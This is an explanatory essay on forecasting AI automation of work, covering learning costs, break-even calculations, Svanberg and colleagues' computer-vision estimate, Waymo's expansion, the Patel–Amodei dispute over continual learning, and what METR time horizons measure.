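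The word limit didn't limit computation, however, because entrants could train on the same text repeatedly. In the 2024 round, models that used more computation tended to score higher. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes over the text, which still allows a model to process a billion words.

Comparing word counts also leaves out most of what surrounds the words in a child's life. A parent holds up a cup while saying "cup", notices whether the child has understood, and tries again if not. Adding images to the text doesn't seem to make up for this, or at least researchers haven't found out how to use them. In 2024 the competition had a category for models trained on both, and no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. No single sense seems essential for learning language, since blind children learn to speak, and deaf children who grow up with a sign language learn it fully.

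The two learners also end up knowing different things. A 13-year-old can follow a dinner conversation but can't draft a lease in Portuguese, and some of the trillions of words a model reads go towards skills like drafting that lease. The ratio of 10,000 isn't a ratio of learning speeds, because the comparison doesn't measure how much each learner needs to reach the same level of ability.

The ratio also doesn't carry over to the next task. If an agent always needed 10,000 times as many examples as a person, it would need 400,000 invoices to match the bookkeeper who needed 40, whereas agent B needed 400. Those invoice figures are invented, but Generalist's robot model did learn simple jobs from a single demonstration, with a 59% success rate. At the same ratio, a person would have to learn those jobs from a ten-thousandth of a demonstration, which is impossible.

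## Using the cost of learning in a forecast of automation

To forecast how much work agents will take over, a forecaster has to estimate what learning costs for each kind of task, work out whether anyone would pay that much, and add up the wages of the tasks for which someone would. Knowing how fast an agent learns one job isn't enough, because tasks differ in how often they come up and in how much an agent can learn from doing them.

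### A forecast for one firm

The plumbing supplier is small enough to serve as an example. The forecaster first groups the supplier's tasks by frequency and by *data yield*, meaning how many examples with a known result the work produces and how soon it produces them.

Invoicing yields plenty of data because it is frequent and the ledger soon shows whether an invoice was right. Chasing late payers is also frequent, but each reminder takes about a month to show a result. Any one firm rarely files tax returns, though an agent can study years of old ones. Firms rarely buy a rival, and each purchase is different.

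The forecaster then estimates each group's learning cost and applies the break-even rule, dividing that cost by the saving per use to get the number of uses needed to break even. Dividing this number by the number of uses a year gives a time in years, to which the forecaster adds the time the agent must spend practising. These figures are invented.

| Task | Uses a year | Wages a year | Saving per use | Learning cost | Practice time | Time until it pays |
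|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoicing | 1,500 | $7,500 | $2 | $250 | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| Chasing late payers | 1,200 | $6,000 | $3 | $6,000 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Tax returns | 4 | $2,000 | $300 | $900 | Negligible | 9 months |
| Buying a rival firm | 0.25 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $20,000 | Negligible | 16 years |

Suppose the owner expects her software and discounts to last about five years, so automating a task is worthwhile only if it pays for itself in that time. Three of the four tasks meet that condition, and they account for $15,500 of the $18,000 in wages, or 86%. The last step is to change the learning cost, including the cost of practice, and see which tasks no longer meet the condition.

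| Learning cost | Tasks that pay within five years | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the estimate | All four | 100% |
| As estimated | Invoicing, late payers, tax returns | 86% |
| Twice the estimate | Invoicing, tax returns | 53% |
| Ten times the estimate | Invoicing | 42% |

Invoicing passes in every row, so a forecaster can be confident about it while knowing very little about how fast agents learn. Chasing late payers no longer passes if the estimate is wrong by a factor of two. If there is only enough money to measure how much an agent must learn for one task, that task should be chasing late payers.

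The 86% is the share of wages paid for tasks worth automating. The firm saves a smaller share because people still check and correct the agent's work. In the base case, it saves $7,800 a year, or 43% of the wages.

The forecaster also has to decide who can share what the agent learns. One supplier needs 20 months to send 2,000 reminders. If 500 suppliers let a software company pool their records, together they send that many in about a day, and the agent spends most of its learning time waiting for replies. With five rounds of reminders, it could finish learning in five months.

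A task doesn't belong in the table if an agent has failed it at every amount of practice anyone has tried. The amount of practice the agent needs is then unknown and may be infinite, so entering a large number would make the forecast look better informed than it is.

### An early estimate for computer vision

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) made an estimate of this kind for American businesses. Most earlier studies had measured "exposure", or whether AI might be able to do a task, but not whether a firm would pay for it. Svanberg and colleagues studied only computer vision, software that interprets images, because its costs were better understood than those of other AI.

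They went through O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation, and found 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that a vision system might take over. Workers who knew the jobs reported how accurate the system would need to be. From the accuracy and an estimate of the task's complexity, the team calculated how much training data a system would need, and then its cost over five years:

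$$C = E + D + T + \sum_{t=0}^{4}\left[\frac{M + D'}{1.05^{\,t}} + \frac{R + T'}{(1.05 \times 1.22)^{t}}\right]$$

E is the engineering needed to build the system, D the training data and T the computation for training. M is a year's maintenance, R is a year's running costs, and D′ and T′ are the data and computation for retraining the system once a year as conditions change. The 1.05 discounts later spending by 5% a year, and the 1.22 allows for falling chip prices. A firm automates the task if C is less than five years of the wages and benefits it pays people to do the task.

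The team's example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't gone off. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. The team estimated that engineering would cost $1.765 million upfront and about $243,000 a year after that, or $2.87 million over five years. A bakery would need about 220 bakers for the saved wages to cover the engineering cost alone.

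Most American firms are more like the bakery than a car factory. Vision tasks made up 1.6% of pay in non-farm businesses, but automating them was worthwhile for only 23% of that pay, or 0.4% of all pay. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed that engineering cost a fifth as much, that share rose from 23% to no more than 33%. Even with free data, free computation and a small engineering team, it reached only 49%. The work is spread across so many small firms that automating each further share of it requires a much larger fall in cost.

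The engineering figure is the weakest part. It came from a single earlier project that predicted time series and did not involve images, and the team applied it to every task. The sensitivity tests reduce this concern, but they assume that each firm has its own system built. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises the study, predicts that firms will first quickly automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, then automate the rest only when systems become much cheaper or are sold in new ways.

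### What general models changed

General models have weakened two assumptions in that estimate. One is that a firm must pay for a system of its own. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up partly by the same team, assumes instead that a firm starts with an existing model that has some ability at the task and decides whether to pay for more. The existing ability is enough for some tasks, but for others the firm has to buy data and computation, and each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

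The other assumption is that the system replaces the person completely. Li and colleagues instead let a firm stop at whatever accuracy is cheapest and keep people for the remaining work, which they measure by the uncertainty the system leaves. Suppose an inspector has to sort faults into eight equally likely kinds, which takes three yes-or-no questions. If a system narrows the choice to two kinds, one question is left, and if the inspector's time is proportional to the uncertainty, the system has removed two-thirds of the work. Automating the last question might cost more than automating the first two, so many firms would do best to leave it to a person permanently.

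Li and colleagues find that it is worthwhile for individual firms to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly by automating part of a task. The earlier estimate of 23% came from a team that modelled the decision differently, so the lower figure doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive. The percentage rises substantially when many firms use the same system, as it did for the 500 suppliers with one invoicing program.

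General models also change which cost matters. In the 2024 estimate, most of the money goes to building, maintaining and retraining the system. Processing an image costs almost nothing, since one rented chip could handle about 14,000 a second. A general model that reasons about each image is cheap to set up but more expensive per use, like the general agent for invoicing.

Suppose the bakery can set up such a model for $1,000 and pays 5 cents for each of 60,000 checks a year. It then spends $3,000 a year to replace $14,000 of work, and recovers the $1,000 in about five weeks. But the model frees only about 29 minutes a day for each of five bakers, and the owner can't lay off a baker whose work has fallen by 6%. Unless the bakers have something useful to do with that time, the bakery saves nothing, even if teaching the model to recognise mould cost very little.

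### The chief executive's job

Buying a rival firm failed the test because it is rare and yields little data. Ngo thought the most important jobs were like this, and gave running a company as an example. A chief executive has to judge markets, people and risks together, in circumstances that keep changing, and may not find out for years whether a decision was right. If it takes five years to see whether a strategy worked, 500 large companies produce about 100 results a year. Matching AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess would then take 440,000 years, and the early results would come from firms that no longer existed.

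Since nobody can train a system directly on that many careers, Ngo concluded that an AI chief executive would have to learn its skills elsewhere and carry them over to the job, as human chief executives do. Ngo therefore expected general agents to do such jobs before any system trained specifically for them.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a different future, in which AI is a growing collection of services that each do a bounded task. Developing a new service is a set of tasks too, such as gathering data, choosing a training method and testing the result, and AI can take these over one at a time. Eventually a customer could ask for a service to do a new task and get one with hardly any human work. The collection could then do almost anything without needing any part of it to be a general agent that learns on the job.

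Ngo's agent needs little practice for a new task, while Drexler's development process may use a great deal of practice and computation, as long as people don't have to supply them. For invoicing, the two could cost the same, and a customer might not notice the difference. The difference matters for tasks where practice is scarce, such as a chief executive's work.

A defender of Drexler's view could argue that the job can be split among several services. One could forecast demand, another could draft contracts, and a third could compare candidates for finance director. Each would have far more data to learn from than there is for the job as a whole, and together they would do much of a chief executive's weekly work. Somebody would still have to decide whether to spend the money on a factory or a takeover, and splitting up the job provides no more data for that decision. If a person kept making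 it, services would have automated most of the work without producing an AI chief executive. The argument therefore depends partly on whether firms want to automate the whole job or only most of it.

Neither prediction has clearly proved right. General models have spread much as Ngo expected, and the same model may now write code, answer customers and play unfamiliar games. But their developers also pay for practice environments for particular programs and professions, which looks more like Drexler's approach. As Drexler predicted, AI agents can now train small specialised models, at about $50 each, although those agents are themselves general. His view is also hard to refute because it allows services to share parts, so he could count a single general model with 500 sets of instructions as 500 services.

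The forecast about chief executives can't be checked yet, because companies have not given the job to an AI of either kind, apart from a few publicity stunts.

### Driverless taxis

Ngo expected the task-based approach to work best for some jobs, such as driving. Companies can collect data from millions of miles of driving, simulate more miles, and score much of the driving automatically.

Ngo was right about the order of events. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, using a system built and trained for driving. The leading general model at the time, GPT-3, could continue a piece of text but couldn't book a taxi or drive one. The forecast wasn't very bold, however, because he published it only weeks before the Phoenix opening, when Waymo had already been testing driverless cars there for years.

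Waymo's expansion to a new city shows how much of the learning carries over. In Phoenix, Waymo began carrying members of the public with a safety driver in 2017, and opened its driverless service to everyone about three and a half years later. It announced plans for Miami in December 2024 and took its first public riders there in January 2026, about 13 months later. Waymo also needed that time to arrange permits, depots and charging points, so the system needed at most 13 months to learn Miami, and perhaps far less. The 13 months also don't measure how much driving the system needed, because many cars can drive at once.

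A licensed driver who moves from Phoenix to Miami can drive to work the next morning. But driverless services still need maps, test drives and local staff for each city, so people have to repeat some of the work, though much less than starting again would take.

Suppose it costs $50 million to prepare a city for driverless taxis, and each ride saves $5 compared with a human driver. By the break-even rule, the service needs 10 million rides to pay for the preparation. A city with 10,000 rides a day would reach that number in under three years, and a town with 200 rides a day would take 137 years. These figures are invented, but with any large cost per place, driverless taxis would reach small towns only after that cost had fallen a long way. A forecaster who treated driving as one task, already solved, would expect them everywhere at about the same time.

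### Whether agents have to learn on the job

Offices differ from one another more than streets do. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that these differences would hold back the automation of ordinary work, because language models don't improve with experience as employees do. He had spent over 100 hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips from his interviews, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks. Their work was decent from the start but didn't get better, while his human editors kept noticing what he and his audience liked.

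Patel compared the usual remedy, written instructions, to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next a note about what went wrong. He thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped that day. He gave even odds that an AI could do a small firm's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that one could learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032.

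In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added an argument based on AI companies' spending on environments where models practice using browsers and Excel. If models were about to learn on the job, he reasoned, this spending would be pointless, and if they weren't, human-level AI was not close.

Patel's best example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel agreed, but thought it wouldn't be worth the trouble, because each laboratory prepares slides differently and the next small task would need its own training.

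The break-even rule supports him, at least with plausible numbers. If a custom training run costs $5,000 and saves the laboratory $2 on each of 300 slides a year, it takes more than eight years to pay for itself. If the biologist can instead explain the difference to an agent in ten minutes, and the agent remembers it, the savings cover the biologist's time within days. So a job made of many small local tasks stays with people until agents can learn each one cheaply, even if every task is easy to train for.

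The dilemma about spending is weaker. A company that sells a model to a million firms may well pay $300,000 once for the model to practise using a common program, since that is only 30 cents a firm, even if every agent could have learnt the program by itself in an afternoon. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to the company. Nobody has measured that share well.

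### Replies to Patel

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei replied that practice environments are meant to give models broad training. GPT-1 learnt from a narrow collection of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learnt from the wider web and could do things nobody had trained it for. Amodei expects practice on many tasks to have the same effect.

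He relies on the model's input to supply whatever is specific to a workplace. He said that a million tokens would take him days or weeks to read, and that a coding agent that reads a firm's code picks up in minutes what takes a new engineer months. He thought broad training and long inputs might be enough without continual learning, and that Anthropic had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two anyway.

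Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of what an engineer needs to know is already in the code. He also cited a study in which experienced developers thought AI tools had made them more productive, although their output had fallen by about 20%. The study dates from 2025, and the tools have improved a lot since then. But the developers were working on software they knew well, where an agent's lack of local knowledge matters most. Amodei replied from first-hand experience that Anthropic's own productivity gains were unambiguous, though his company sells the tools.

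How useful long inputs are depends partly on their price. At 4,000 tokens an invoice, the plumbing supplier produces 6 million tokens of experience a year. In January 2026, the longest inputs held 1 to 2 million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts their growth at 30-fold a year, but that rate can't have lasted, because it would have raised the limit from 128,000 tokens in late 2023 to more than 100 million by late 2025.

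Even if the model had room for a whole year's text, rereading it for each invoice would cost $90 at $15 per million tokens. A 90% discount for text the model had already processed would lower the cost to $9, still more than the $5 the clerk costs. To match the clerk's cost, the agent would have to work from a selection of the text.

Other critics thought Patel was asking for more than automation requires. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". He may be right, but he predicts this without arguing for it, and he doesn't address who would write down the knowledge that a workplace has never recorded.

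Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's post, including the rough date of 2032 for dramatic change. But in a comment under it, he disputed that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from human practice. He argued that people notice when something went well and adjust, and that an AI could do the same with feedback from colleagues and its own judgement of its work. Current systems judge themselves less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree. He also pointed out that agents failed on many tasks because of other problems, such as getting confused, rather than because they couldn't learn on the job.

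Another commenter, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research, so that an advance that seems likely to arrive in 2032 would come sooner. Patel considers it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to learn.

### Where the dispute stands

Some predictions are now due or nearly due. Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected someone to solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. On 7 August 2026, Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, still described it as a future development and maintained that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if they keep only notes between sessions. Two other forecasts won't be due for years. Patel predicted that human-level learning would take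 5 to 10 years from December 2025, and Amodei had a hunch, which he rated at about 50%, that within one to three years an AI would match a video editor with six months' experience.

Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as a solution. Google's Nested Learning, which gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, attracted a lot of attention in late 2025. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He wants a system that finds its own training data in new experience and works out what problem it faces, which is a much higher standard than office work requires.

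Patel's saxophone comparison also assumes that every student is a beginner. A language model with notes is more like an experienced clarinettist who picks up a saxophone with another player's advice. Good notes should help her more than they would help a beginner. In the tests described earlier, a record of past attempts raised one agent's success rate from under a third to about half, but that is still poor for an employee, and the tests covered only narrow settings. Patel's comparison probably holds best for tasks that depend on taste, like video editing, and worst for tasks like applying discounts and tax rules.

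A forecaster can use the dispute without settling it. The firm pays for teaching once if the agent keeps what it learns, but pays for some of it again with every use if the agent forgets. Suppose the supplier's clerk earns $40 an hour and spends two minutes re-explaining something for each invoice. That costs $1.33 and cuts the saving per invoice from $2 to 67 cents, so the firm needs 375 invoices to break even instead of 125. At four minutes, the explanations cost $2.67, which is more than the $2 saving, so the firm never breaks even.

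Patel and Amodei also disagree about what slow adoption shows. Patel thinks it is evidence that AI lacks human abilities, since an AI that had them could read all of a firm's messages in minutes and would be easier to take on than a new employee. Amodei says that large firms take months longer than start-ups to adopt even a product that works, because of legal checks, security rules and the need to persuade managers. Such delays certainly exist, so firms may automate well after it starts to pay under the break-even rule. But they can't explain why Patel, who runs his own business and wanted the tools to work, still hired people.

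### What time horizons measure

Many forecasts rely instead on a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, which METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the model takes.

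The people METR compares with the model know their field but are new to the particular task and project, and they get roughly the same instructions as the model. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that someone familiar with the project would probably need less time.

METR also runs each task six times independently, so nothing the model learns in one run carries over to the next. A horizon therefore measures what an agent can do on its first day in a job. It doesn't show whether the agent would be better after six months in the same job, which is what Patel and Amodei disagree about.

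An invented example shows how much this can matter. A new clerk gets 50% of her work right in the first month, 65% in the second, 80% in the third, 90% in the fourth and 95% from then on. An agent gets 75% right from the start and never improves. The agent scores much higher in a first-day test, but the clerk averages 87% over the first year and is 20 points ahead in the second.

Horizons therefore tend to overstate automation in jobs where experience matters a lot. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours might take someone who already does the job only two, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon would match two hours of that person's work. METR gives two more reasons for caution. Its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and agents did noticeably worse on messier tasks or when people judged the work as a whole. Horizons in other fields also differ greatly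 from those in software.

In other jobs, a horizon can understate how much an agent can automate. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could split them up. A year of invoicing is 1,500 short tasks, so an agent with a horizon of less than an hour might do all of it. A horizon also doesn't account for anything a firm can add, such as a page of instructions, old examples, or notes from 500 other suppliers. If an agent can learn from those, it may handle work well beyond what you would expect from its first-day score.

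The 50% standard can overstate or understate how useful an agent is. Getting half of a firm's invoices wrong would be a disaster, but if a program can check each result for a few cents, an agent that succeeds half the time can try again. Retrying only helps with tasks the agent sometimes completes. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third.

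METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so for the newest models the number is weak evidence even of first-day performance. Longer tasks would extend the range of measurement, but agents would still start each run with nothing learned from earlier ones. To measure learning, a tester could give an agent 50 related jobs from one workplace, let it keep its records, and compare its results on the last ten with those of a copy whose records were wiped before each job. If people did the same 50 jobs, the forecaster could also see whether and when they overtake the agent.
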